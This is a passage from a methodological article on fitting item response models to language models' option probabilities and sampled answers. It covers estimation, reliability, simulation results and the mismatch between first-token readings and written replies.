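where c_j = 1.702a_j and β_j = −c_jb_j. Rewriting the discrimination and difficulty as a slope and an intercept makes the updates simpler. The derivative for a cell is Wμ − Y, so taken alone the example would pull μ toward 3.7/6, or .62.

The algorithm starts from rough values, with every slope at 1 and with traits and intercepts taken from the log-odds of the overall proportions. It then alternates:

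1. Hold the items fixed and update each respondent's trait.
2. Hold the traits fixed and update each item's slope and intercept.
3. Shift and stretch the scale so that it meets the chosen constraints.

It repeats the cycle until the values converge. The third step subtracts a constant m from every trait and divides by a constant s, then compensates by multiplying each slope by s and adding c_jm to each intercept. In the leaderboard application, the constraints give the traits a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the respondents with probability data. Takayama and Shimizu instead fixed the average intercept and the average log slope at 0 for their simulated item estimates.

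The criterion can have more than one local minimum because c_jθ_i is a product of two unknowns, so the algorithm may converge without finding the lowest one. Takayama and Shimizu also caution that standard quasi-likelihood theory does not guarantee correct estimates here, because the number of traits and item parameters grows with the data. Their simulations used at least 25 items and usually 100. Estimating traits as separate parameters is riskier with a short questionnaire, where each θ is estimated from few answers and the estimated discriminations tend to be too high.

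For ordered options, the counts and the probability vectors add up in the same way. An option that appears six times in ten answers and has a reported probability of .60 gets Y_k = 6.6, the cell has W = 11, and the fit maximises the sum of Σ_k Y_k log P_k(θ) over all cells. This extension, which is also a derivation, uses the same alternating steps and scale constraints, but the second step must keep each item's thresholds in order, and the common-mean assumption now applies to every option.

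Probability vectors do have the practical advantage of nearly always giving a finite estimate of θ. When a respondent gives the highest answer to every positively worded item, no finite estimate exists, because a larger θ always fits better. For a similar reason, Takayama and Shimizu had to drop one of their trait estimates based only on right-or-wrong records. A vector nearly always leaves some probability on the lower options, which prevents this.

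### Models for a continuous response

A researcher can also specify a full distribution for the reported number. All the models below take one number between 0 and 1 per cell. For a right-or-wrong item, this number is the probability of the correct option.

Samejima extended the GRM to continuous answers in *Homogeneous Case of the Continuous Response Model* (1973). The separate thresholds b₂, b₃ and so on become a curve b(x), which gives the trait level at which a respondent is as likely as not to answer x or higher. In logistic form,

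P(X ≥ x | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b(x))))

and a common choice is b(x) = b + log(x / (1 − x)) / α. The log-odds of the response then centre on α(θ − b), with a spread proportional to α/a. One parameter therefore governs how steeply the response rises and another can adjust the scatter, two effects that the discrimination has to handle alone in the ordinary GRM.

The drawback of putting token probabilities on the log-odds scale is that it exaggerates differences between very small probabilities. Probabilities of .001 and .00001 are 4.6 units apart, about as far as .09 is from .91, even though the model almost never gives the answer in either case. The quasi-likelihood, by contrast, barely distinguishes the two small probabilities.

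*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) fits Beta-IRT to benchmark questions. This model keeps the 2PL curve as the mean μ and places a Beta distribution around it. A positive precision φ determines how tightly the responses cluster, and their variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ). The same model can use either the probability of the correct option or the share of correct answers among many samples as the response.

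Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, also use a Beta distribution but put traits and difficulties on a scale from 0 to 1. The two parameters of the distribution are (θ/δ)^a and ((1 − θ)/(1 − δ))^a, where δ is the difficulty, and the mean is

1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^a (θ/(1 − θ))^(−a))

Chen and colleagues tested β³-IRT on students' answers in 33 online courses. In every course, it predicted better than Noel and Dauvier's earlier Beta model, even though Chen and colleagues had added a discrimination parameter to that model. They attribute the improvement to the wider variety of curves β³-IRT can produce. That explanation is doubtful, because their formula is the ordinary 2PL curve with log(θ/(1 − θ)) as the trait and log(δ/(1 − δ)) as the difficulty. The two models can therefore fit the same sets of mean responses. A likelier cause is that β³-IRT drew its traits and difficulties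 from distributions based on each student's and question's record of right and wrong answers, while the earlier model drew them from a standard normal distribution.

In β³-IRT, when the trait equals the difficulty, both Beta parameters are 1, so every token probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, regardless of the discrimination. Beta-IRT avoids this by estimating φ.

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) compares binary scoring with what it calls a continuous response model, on multiple-choice questions in many languages. The continuous score is the probability of the correct option after rescaling over the option tokens, and the curve is logistic with every discrimination fixed at 1. Binary scoring predicted held-out responses better with both fitting methods they tried. They suspect token probabilities are noisy and poorly calibrated. The test may also have favoured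 binary scoring, since two of its four measures, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, require a right-or-wrong outcome. If the correct option has probability .40 and is still the most probable, the argmax answer is always correct, but a model trained on the .40 will underpredict it.

| Approach | Mean response | Spread around the mean | Accepts exact 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional quasi-likelihood | 2PL curve | Left open | Yes |
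| Samejima's continuous model, with the log-odds curve | Close to a logistic curve when the spread is small | Set by α/a | No |
| Beta-IRT | 2PL curve | Estimated through φ | No |
| β³-IRT | 2PL curve in the log-odds of θ | Follows from θ, δ and a | No |

The data can contain exact zeros, which the weighted criterion accepts and a Beta model does not. For example, Fei and colleagues assigned a probability of 0 to every option missing from the 20 most probable tokens that a commercial service returned. *Fractional Response Outcomes*, a guide to an R package for such data, adds that a Beta model's estimates can be inconsistent if the true distribution is not a Beta. The quasi-likelihood seems the safer default for option probabilities because their distribution across language models is largely unknown.

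### What a single expected score leaves out

Using any of these continuous models on a five-point item requires reducing the vector to one number. The usual candidate is the expected score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Model A's 3.68 becomes (3.68 − 1)/4 = .67, and Model B's 3.98 becomes .745.

The most obvious loss in a continuous model with one location per item is the thresholds. The model can estimate where the average answer crosses the middle of the scale, but not how far apart "agree" and "strongly agree" lie.

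Discrimination also changes meaning. In a GRM the expected score is 1 plus the sum of four logistic curves, one per threshold, and that sum rises more gradually than any of them. The worked item has a discrimination of 1.5, but a single logistic curve with the same slope at the middle of the scale would have a discrimination of about 0.85, even though the item separates respondents exactly as well as before.

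The trait estimates can also differ. With the GRM's parameters fixed, fitting the full vectors gives estimates of 0.41 for Model A and 0.75 for Model B. Matching the expected score instead leaves Model A's estimate at 0.41 but raises Model B's to 0.85, because the expected score doesn't capture that Model B's probability is almost entirely on option 4. The estimated difference between the two models grows from 0.34 to 0.43.

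In the generalized partial credit model, unlike the GRM, two vectors with the same expected score always give the same θ when the item parameters are fixed. This is because the derivative of the weighted criterion with respect to θ is a times the difference between the observed and the predicted expected score. The item's step parameters still depend on the whole vector. Researchers who have only expected scores lose less information by thinking in terms of this model than in terms of a GRM.

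### How much should one vector count?

Because a probability vector has no trial size, the researcher has to choose its weight. Multiplying every vector by 100 leaves the peak of the criterion in the same place but makes the curvature there 100 times as large. For Model A on the worked item, this reduces the conventional standard error of θ from 1.20 to 0.12, although the data are the same.

The sandwich estimator removes this problem only when every cell has the same weight, because the factor of 100 then cancels. If one respondent supplies a vector that counts as one observation and another supplies 100 sampled answers, the second respondent has about 100 times as much influence on the thresholds. Takayama and Shimizu give every observation a weight of one, and their simulations show that adding noisy right-or-wrong records at that weight can make item estimates worse.

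Bayesian fits are more sensitive to the weight given to the probability vector, because the prior's weight is fixed. Under a standard normal prior, if the vector counts as one answer, the trait estimate for Model A on this one item is 0.17, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.77. If the vector counts as 100 answers, the estimate rises to 0.40 and the standard deviation falls to 0.12.

Beta-IRT is one way to estimate from the data how many sampled answers a reported probability is worth, using a precision parameter φ. When φ = 99, a reported probability has the same variance as the share of correct answers in 100 draws. The estimate of φ reflects how closely respondents follow the fitted curves, not merely how stable each respondent's probabilities are from run to run. Closeness to the curves is more relevant because a language model's probabilities can be perfectly stable and still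 be poor evidence about a trait if the model has an unusual view of one item.

No comparable estimate exists for five-option vectors in a GRM. A Dirichlet distribution with means P_k(θ) could supply one, since it generalises the Beta to several shares, but it would have the same problem with exact zeros. The simplest defensible choice is to give every cell a total weight of 1, which for cells with sampled answers instead of a vector means dividing the counts by the number of draws. The standard errors then come from the sandwich estimator.

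## How much precision do token probabilities add?

Suppose for now that a model's option probabilities and its sampled answers describe the same distribution, so both inputs have the same mean. The only difference left between them is noise. Model A's probabilities (.02, .08, .20, .60 and .10) give an expected score of 3.68 and a variance of

.02(1 − 3.68)² + .08(2 − 3.68)² + .20(3 − 3.68)² + .60(4 − 3.68)² + .10(5 − 3.68)² = 0.70

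One sampled answer therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.84, and the mean of 30 independent answers has a standard error of 0.84/√30, or about 0.15. Model B assigns a probability of .90 to option 4, so its answers have a standard deviation of 0.40, and the mean of about seven has the same standard error.

Sampling noise is only one reason why answers to an item vary across a data set. Models also differ in their expected scores. Let σ²_B be the variance of the expected scores among models and σ²_W the average variance of a single answer within a model. The average score on an item, over N models that each answer n times, has a standard error of

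√((σ²_B + σ²_W / n) / N)

More draws shrink only the second term. Exact option probabilities remove that term, as infinitely many draws would, but they do not change σ²_B / N.

### The reliability of one answer

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few estimates of the relative size of the two variances on questionnaire items. The paper reanalyses data from 50 language models that had answered 45 psychological questionnaires at temperature 1, with one answer per item and a fresh context each time. Some of the questionnaires overlapped, so the models had answered about fifty items twice. Across models, the two answers to the same item correlated at .53 on average. This correlation, computed without an IRT model, estimates the reliability σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W), so nearly half of the variation among models' single answers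 to an item was noise.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of n answers when one answer has reliability ρ:

ρ_n = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Answers per item | Standard error for Model A | Reliability | Standard error of an item's average over 40 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | .53 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.37 | .85 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.26 | .92 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.15 | .97 | 0.14 |
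| Exact probabilities | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |

The last column assumes that all 40 models are as variable as Model A. With a reliability of .53, this implies a standard deviation of 0.89 among their expected scores. Most of the gain comes from the first five draws. A study with one answer per item would need about 75 models to match exact probabilities from 40 models, so for this purpose using the probabilities helps a little less than doubling the number of models.

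The formula assumes that all draws come from the same distribution, that their errors are independent, and that the group of models stays the same. A group of more similar models would have a lower reliability even if each model's answers varied just as much. The formula also assumes that the .53 reflects only sampling noise. If the overlapping questionnaires presented an item slightly differently, part of the disagreement would remain however many answers one drew.

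Other repeats in the same study suggest a wide range. When 41 of the models answered a new set of items, exact repeats within that session correlated between .57 and .82. Among 206 open-weight models, many of them small, the two repeated items managed only .25 and .49. Ten draws would raise a reliability of .25 to .77, and thirty would raise it to .91. (At temperature 0, as Plisiecki and colleagues note, repeats would agree by construction, so they would give no information about this.)

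These values are all lower than the .975 that Okada and colleagues found for a single round of GPT-5's desirability ratings. That figure measures how well one model's ratings distinguish a hundred very different statements, which is easier than distinguishing models by their answers to the same statement.

The reliability also describes only the expected score. A GRM's outer thresholds depend on how often respondents choose the extreme options, and sampling measures rare answers inefficiently. Model A gives option 1 a probability of .02, so a sample of thirty answers will contain no 1s more than half the time. Estimating that probability with a standard error of .002 would take about 4,900 draws, while one reading of the token probabilities gives it directly. Measuring rare answers is probably the strongest statistical reason to use token probabilities in a GRM.

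Token probabilities are not exact either. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that they vary between identical runs on graphics processors, noticeably for probabilities between .1 and .9 and much less near 0 or 1. Few token probabilities have a standard deviation above the .05 mentioned earlier, and even at .05, a single reading of a probability of .50 would be as precise as estimating it from 100 sampled answers.

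### From items to traits

A trait estimate combines many items, so some of the noise averages out even with one answer per item. Plisiecki and colleagues apply the Spearman–Brown formula to items instead of draws and conclude that about 12 items give a reliability of .93. This is too optimistic because it treats different items as repeated measurements of the same thing. By the same formula, 24 items should reach .96, but their 24-item scales had internal consistencies (Cronbach's α) of .82 to .94.

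The shortfall comes from stable differences between models that affect one item and not the others. We can roughly estimate the size of these differences from the items in their original wording. One scale measures how readily a model claims distress and loss of control, and the other how readily it claims warmth and meaning. Their α values were .94 and .87, which imply average correlations between items of .39 and .22, respectively. Single answers to the same items eight months apart correlated at .56 on average. Based on these correlations, the variance of a single answer divides as follows.

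| Source | Distress scale | Warmth scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the scale's other items | .39 | .22 |
| Stable but specific to the item | .17 | .34 |
| Noise | .44 | .44 |

This breakdown predicts that scores on the two whole scales will correlate at about .96 and .93 with scores on the same scales eight months later. The observed correlation was .93 for both, so the breakdown seems roughly right.

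Exact probabilities would remove the third row and leave the second. For the 24-item scales, α would rise from .94 to .98 and from .87 to .94. With 12 items, it would rise from .89 to .97 and from .77 to .88. The probabilities therefore improve trait estimates most on short questionnaires.

The gain is larger for an item's discrimination, which describes how the item relates to the trait. If we treat that relation as linear, exact expected scores from ten models would determine an item's slope about as precisely as one sampled answer per item from each of 37 models on the distress scale, or 23 on the warmth scale. With ten sampled answers per item, only 11 to 13 models would be needed for the same precision.

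### What simulations found for right-or-wrong items

Takayama and Shimizu tested their quasi-likelihood method on simulated right-or-wrong items, where the true parameters are known. Most of their experiments used 100 items, with true discriminations between 0.5 and 2, difficulties between −2 and 2, and normally distributed abilities. For each item, each respondent supplied five right-or-wrong answers, five reported probabilities of the correct option, or both. They repeated each condition 100 times.

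The simulated probabilities came from a Beta distribution around the 2PL curve. Where the curve passes through .50, their standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.50 for a right-or-wrong answer, so one probability gave as much information about the mean as 21 answers. Takayama and Shimizu say they chose this noise level and did not calibrate it to real data. Only the direction of the advantage is guaranteed, because a number between 0 and 1 can never vary more than a right-or-wrong answer with the same mean.

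With 100 respondents, probabilities alone recovered the item and ability parameters most accurately, and right-or-wrong answers alone did worst. Using both for every respondent came second, so adding the answers to the probabilities made the estimates worse. Probabilities reduced the errors in the item parameters at every sample size, but for every type of data those errors fell at the same rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of respondents, at least from 100 respondents up.

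Takayama and Shimizu then added respondents to an existing sample of 100. When the original sample had right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 respondents with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong answers. When the original sample had probabilities, adding respondents with right-or-wrong answers at first made the item estimates worse. The estimated abilities of the original respondents changed little in either case, since their data stayed the same.

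More data can make an average less precise here because the method weights every observation equally. The average of 100 observations with a standard deviation of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.011. Adding 100 observations with a standard deviation of 0.50 raises it to 0.026. The standard error is still 0.014 with 1,000 added, and it returns to 0.011 only after about 1,900. An equally weighted average improves only if the new observations have less than about twice the variance of the old ones. Giving the noisier observations less weight would avoid the problem.

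The size of these effects depends on an assumption that favours probabilities. In the simulation, each of the five repeats has fresh noise around the curve, so the noise averages out. But a real model's training data may include an obscure fact that helps with a particular question, or the model may misinterpret the question, and then all five repeats are off in the same direction. Suppose that, among models of equal ability, the probability of getting an item right averages .50 with a standard deviation of .20. The mean of five answers then has a variance of .082, and the mean of five reported probabilities has a variance of .042. The advantage of probabilities would drop from 21-fold to just under twofold, and adding right-or-wrong respondents would no longer do harm.

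Real data give a figure between these two. For the 22 models with both kinds of record on the MMLU benchmark, the standard error of ability was typically a little over three times as large with right-or-wrong records as with probabilities, so right-or-wrong records would need roughly ten times as many items to be as precise. This comparison also favours probabilities, because the item parameters came almost entirely from probability records. Collecting more answers to each item at temperature 0 would not have closed the gap.

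### Are two respondents enough?

Truong and colleagues claim a much larger benefit for Beta-IRT. They report that it estimates item parameters reliably from as few as 2 respondents, 30 to 60 times fewer than an IRT model fitted to right-or-wrong answers needs. In their simulation, between 2 and 128 respondents answered 100 questions. The right-or-wrong data contained one random answer per question, while the probability data contained the true probability plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

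In the version with equal discriminations, probabilities from two respondents were enough to recover the difficulties with an error below 0.05, while comparable accuracy required right-or-wrong answers from at least 64 respondents. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because when every discrimination is 1, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. A single respondent's nearly exact probabilities therefore determine all 100 difficulties, apart from a constant that the scale convention fixes anyway.

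Estimating discriminations as well was much harder. The error stayed below 0.7 at every sample size, but that is large when the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1. Right-or-wrong data matched the accuracy of token probabilities at around 128 respondents. The "30 to 60 times" figure seems to come from dividing 64 and 128 by 2, the smallest sample size tested. Since a GRM also estimates a discrimination for every item, the relevant result is the less impressive one, where discriminations are estimated too.

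The gain in precision depends even more on the noise level. If reported probabilities vary around a curve with standard deviation s, then at the point where the curve passes through .50, one probability gives as much information as single answers from .25/s² respondents.

| Standard deviation around the curve | Single-answer respondents that one probability replaces |
|---|---|
| .01 (Truong and colleagues) | 2,500 |
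| .05 | 100 |
| .11 (Takayama and Shimizu) | 21 |
| .20 | 6 |

A value of .01 is plausible for the noise between identical runs, but it is far too small for the simulation, where it has to cover every way a model can depart from the curve. It implies that two models of equal ability typically give the correct option probabilities within about .014 of each other on any given question. Mohammadi's four invisible characters changed one unchanged model's probability by .093.

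Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU also contradicts it. In the six subjects they examined closely, one dimension explained at most 64 per cent of the variation between items, in high school psychology. In abstract algebra it explained 26 per cent. Noise of .01 around a single curve could hardly leave a third of the variation unexplained in a subject whose items separate models well. Anyone who fits Beta-IRT to real data can check this directly, because 1 + φ estimates the same number as the table's second column.

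### Why more draws don't add respondents

Truong and colleagues conclude from their simulation that evaluations of language models can use probabilities or repeated sampling to compensate for having few models, whereas human testing becomes reliable by adding test takers. Both methods do reduce sampling noise, but item parameters describe how answers change across respondents with different traits. Ten models provide ten points on each item's curve, and knowing those points exactly doesn't show where an eleventh would fall. Truong and colleagues also observe that language models are fairly homogeneous, which worsens the problem because a narrow range of traits leaves the curve's slope poorly determined.

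Treating repeated draws as respondents hides this limit. If a single answer in Wachter and colleagues' data had a reliability of .53, their 630 runs of six models would estimate an item's average about as precisely as 11 independent respondents would, and standard errors calculated as if all 630 runs were independent would be too small by a factor of 7.5. With higher reliability, the effective number of respondents would be closer to six.

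Takayama and Shimizu describe another study, on medical ethics, that used repeated runs of language models as simulated respondents. Ebara and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with three physicians on 50 clinical scenarios. They fitted 2PL models to the right-or-wrong scores and GRMs to the ordinal ones.

Related models shrink the effective sample too. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a model's series explained 16 to 22 per cent of the variance in scores. If their 183 scored models came in series of ten, and series explained 20 per cent of the variance, they would estimate an average score about as precisely as 65 unrelated models.

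In a study of personas, such as the one by Okada and colleagues, each new persona adds a respondent. But the resulting item parameters apply to that kind of role-play and provide little evidence of how the items would separate different models.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examine how many distinct models an IRT analysis needs. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated responses under three IRT models in 18,000 conditions, and compared four estimation methods. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster alternatives could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when the sample had few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

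Most questionnaires are short enough for the classical methods, so the first problem rarely arises. The second probably does arise, because questionnaire studies often include only a few dozen models, which tend to cluster by developer. A five-option GRM also has five parameters per item, compared with two in a 2PL model. With 40 models and one answer each, only one or two models may choose an extreme option. Probability vectors let all 40 models contribute to every threshold. But if the models fall into three or four clusters along the trait, the thresholds between clusters still depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

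## Do token probabilities match the answers that models write?

The precision estimates so far assumed that a model's option probabilities and its sampled answers describe the same distribution. Two papers from 2024 found that first-token probabilities often favour a different option from the one the model then writes. But in a 2026 study that asked for structured replies, the two kinds of data gave almost identical scores. These findings are compatible because the studies compared the probabilities with different kinds of reply.

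### How a mismatch arises

Model A assigned a combined first-token probability of .50 to the five digits, .30 to "I", and .20 to "As", the start of a refusal. The rescaled digit probabilities describe only the replies that open with a digit. Replies that open with "I" can also end in an answer, and those answers may follow a different distribution.

Let m be the share of answered replies that open with a digit, q_k the rescaled probability of option k, and r_k the share of the other answered replies that choose k. The model then writes answer k with probability

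m q_k + (1 − m) r_k

Refusals contain no answer, so m for Model A is .50/.80, or .625. Suppose most replies that open with "I" give option 2. The table shows the answers Model A would write, and those a variant would write if it gave the digits only .10 of the probability and "I" .70.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled first-token probabilities | .02 | .08 | .20 | .60 | .10 | 3.68 |
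| Replies that open with "I" | .10 | .50 | .30 | .10 | 0 | 2.40 |
| All written answers, Model A | .05 | .24 | .24 | .41 | .06 | 3.20 |
| All written answers, variant | .09 | .45 | .29 | .16 | .01 | 2.56 |

For the variant, the first-token vector still puts .60 on "agree", but the model writes "disagree" more often than anything else.

The error in the expected score is (1 − m) times the difference between 3.68 and 2.40. On a five-point item, the error is at most 4(1 − m), or .04 if 99 per cent of answered replies open with a digit. This assumes that the opening digit is the answer. Letters are riskier labels because "A" can also open an ordinary sentence.

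At temperature 0, a reply that starts with an option label starts with the argmax answer. The written answer can therefore differ from the argmax answer only if the reply starts with something else or the model changes its answer partway through.

### What the 2024 papers measured

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 opinion-poll questions about public issues to six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply at temperature 0. They did not fit an IRT model.

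The answer indicated by token probabilities differed from the written answer in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and in 13.3 per cent for the largest, with 70 billion. The Mistral models generally had lower mismatch rates than the Llama 2 models. Instructing the models to start their answer with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

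The same group also tested right-or-wrong questions from MMLU. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added the Gemma model in the last row below. Its mismatch rates for the other three models are identical to those in the earlier paper, so it contributes new mismatch data for only one model.

| Model | Mismatch on MMLU (%) | Accuracy of written answers (%) | Accuracy of first-token answers (%) |
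|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 50.8 | 30.2 |

In the Mistral 7B v0.2 row, the written and first-token answers differ on one question in ten, but accuracy changes by only 0.4 percentage points because the differences nearly cancel. Differences on single items can cancel in a questionnaire total in the same way, so similar totals are not enough for a GRM, which uses the single items.

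Both papers used temperature 0, so most of these mismatches must come from replies that opened with something other than an option letter. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues report that Llama 2 always starts with a space and Gemma usually starts by repeating the word "Answer:". These openings don't always cause a mismatch. For Llama 2, the most probable option letter still matched the written answer on about half of the questions with the 7B model and about two thirds with the 13B model.

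Wang and colleagues tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, but the answers became only slightly more stable under changes to the question. A fixed offset helps only with replies that follow the usual pattern. When a reply opens with "Sure! The least common multiple...", the second token is no closer to being an answer than the first. The result is therefore evidence against reading at a fixed token number, but not against reading wherever the model states its choice. At temperature 0, the most probable label at that point has to be the one the model writes.

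The prompt can also distort the first-token reading. One version of the poll prompt in *My Answer is C* included a dummy question with "Answer: C" to show the format. With that example, the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent when the prompt simply asked for a letter first. The written answers were spread more evenly. The researchers had shuffled the options, so the content of the answers can't explain the preference for C. On a five-option agree–disagree item in the usual order, C is the neutral midpoint, so the same example would pull every item's expected score towards 3.

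Written answers can also be mismeasured, because someone has to work out which option the text chooses. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand and found that simple string matching identified the right option in only 55 per cent of the test cases. A classifier trained on the labelled replies reached 99 per cent. With a weak parser, some of the apparent mismatch between token probabilities and written answers would have been parsing error, which would also have affected any GRM fitted to the extracted answers.

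### Refusals and option order

The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4 per cent of the poll questions in its written replies, so roughly half of its sampled data would be missing, while its rescaled token probabilities would still fill every cell. Some of the questions offered "Refused" as an option, and first-token probabilities can capture a refusal of that kind, but they can't capture one that the model writes in its own words.

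*My Answer is C* reports that a considerable mismatch remains after setting refusals aside. Even on MMLU, the 7B model refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", so its written answers scored zero, while the first-token method still produced a score.

The papers measured the effect of option order with entropy, which is 0 if the model picks the same content in every order and 1 bit if its picks split evenly between two answers. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues found these values after shuffling the options.

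| Model | First-token answers (bits) | Written answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The gap disappears for the one model with a low mismatch rate. When a model is about to write "Sure", the small probabilities left for A, B, C and D probably reflect a tendency to favour certain letters more than the content of the question. PriDe, a method that estimates and removes this tendency, reduced the bias of the first-token answers. For Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, however, the written answers were still less biased than the corrected first-token answers.

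The poll questions showed a larger gap. With the least restrictive instruction, Llama 2 7B's first-token answers had an entropy of 1.19, while its written answers had an entropy of 0.41. The lower entropy of the written answers is probably partly an artefact, because a model that refuses to answer in every order of the options counts as perfectly consistent. Mixtral showed the opposite pattern, with an entropy of 0.52 for the first token and 0.68 for the text.

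Newer models also show order effects. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier tests of nine models on survey questions, in which every model favoured an option more when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. When the researchers reversed the options, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave fully stable answers in 69 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 50 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 8 per cent.

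If every prompt lists the options of an agree–disagree scale in the same order, a model's preference for the last position can't be distinguished from agreement. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because the same preference affects each one, and neither does using probabilities instead.

### The 2026 comparison with structured replies

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviours typical of chatbots, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. 240 items use a five-point agree–disagree scale, and 60 present a scenario with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, in a new conversation each time. The prompt asked for only a short JSON object, such as {"answer": 4}. Software could extract a valid answer from 99.96 per cent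 of the replies, and no model refused more than 0.1 per cent.

Contreras also computed expected scores from the rescaled token probabilities of the seven models that exposed them: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The two sets of scores correlated at .999 on average. Contreras used factor analysis, not a GRM.

Contreras gives the formula for the expected score but does not state alongside it where in the reply the probabilities were read. The first token is very unlikely, because a JSON reply normally opens with a brace. Digits would have almost no probability there, and what little they had would be unlikely to reproduce the sampled scores this closely. Contreras probably read the probabilities where the model writes the integer after "answer".

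If so, the agreement follows almost directly from the way models generate text. At temperature 1, the software draws the digit from exactly those probabilities, so the mean of many draws has to approach the expected score. The result confirms that the calculation works and that 30 draws are enough for this purpose. It provides little evidence about free-form replies, which was the comparison that failed in 2024. (Two of the seven models reason before answering, and their probabilities at the answer depend on the reasoning that came first, a problem that needs separate treatment.)

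How much the figure reveals about individual items depends on what Contreras correlated, and the text describes item scores in one place and trait scores in another. If each correlation runs over a single model's items, sampling noise alone would bring it below .999 unless the answers hardly varied. For a correlation of .999 with 30 draws, the variance of a single answer could be at most about 6 per cent of the variance of expected scores across items. If those expected scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, that limit would be about 0.09, compared with a variance of 0.70 for Model A.

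That would be surprisingly stable. If a model answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise, the item has a variance of 0.09, and about one such item in 24 would get the same answer in all 30 draws. Contreras reports that no item had zero variance within any model. If this refers to the 30 draws, the correlation more likely describes scores averaged over many items, for which a high correlation is much easier to get. On a 20-item scale, even answers as variable as Model A's would produce correlations of roughly .994 to .999, because the 25 models' scale scores differed so widely.

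Contreras reports that the scores agree but does not compare the full distributions. If the probabilities come from the answer position, the distributions should also agree, apart from sampling noise. The study could have checked this with its existing data by comparing the share of each answer from 1 to 5 with that option's average probability.

The match between token probabilities and written answers also does not make either a good measure of behaviour. The models' self-descriptions correlated at only .09 on average with human ratings of their open-ended replies. The agree–disagree items and the scenario items were written to cover the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated (mean correlation −.07). A study that measures a model's answers to one format very precisely may therefore learn little about its answers to another.

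### Does position or format make the difference?

The 2024 and 2026 studies differ in several ways, including the age and size of the models, the sensitivity of the questions, the format of the reply and the position at which the probabilities were read. Ahnert and colleagues' comparison of generation methods separates some of these differences. They had open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how real survey participants, described in the prompt, had answered political questions. Each question appeared in four layouts, with the options either written out or indexed by letter, and in either the original or reversed order.

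The table includes the four of the eight methods that are relevant to this question. Fleiss's κ measures how well a method's answers agreed across the four layouts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The last column covers the study's only ordinal items, seven five-point questions about social change. It shows the change in distance between the predicted and human answer distributions, relative to first-token probabilities, for which the distance is .070. A positive number means a worse fit.

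| Method | κ, 7–8B models | κ, 32–70B models | Change in distance, five-point items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | .23 | .27 | baseline |
| First token, vocabulary restricted to the options | .15 | .53 | +.008 |
| Restricted vocabulary after "My answer is" | .24 | .32 | +.002 |
| One generated answer in a JSON field | .49 | .74 | +.012 |

Restricting the vocabulary at the first token shouldn't remove the mismatch, because it is the same operation as rescaling. It helps when the ordinary method returns only the most probable tokens and an option isn't among them, which may explain some of the rise from .27 to .53 for large models. The averages leave out runs with more than 10 per cent invalid answers, so the two rows may also cover different runs.

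Starting the model's reply with fixed words such as "My answer is" allows the probabilities to be measured closer to the answer, but it improved agreement with written answers only slightly. The model might have worded its own reply quite differently. It might also follow the fixed words with "that", a colon or a quotation mark, which again leaves only a small share of the probability for the options. A prefix works best when it leads the model to name an option immediately, which researchers can check by adding up the probabilities of the options at that point.

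The JSON format was clearly the most stable of the four, except among the smallest models, where all four did poorly. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that restricted formats resemble the tasks models practise during instruction training. JSON also makes the position of the answer unambiguous. However, Ahnert and colleagues generated answers at that position without reading the token probabilities, so they did not test the method that Contreras appears to have used.

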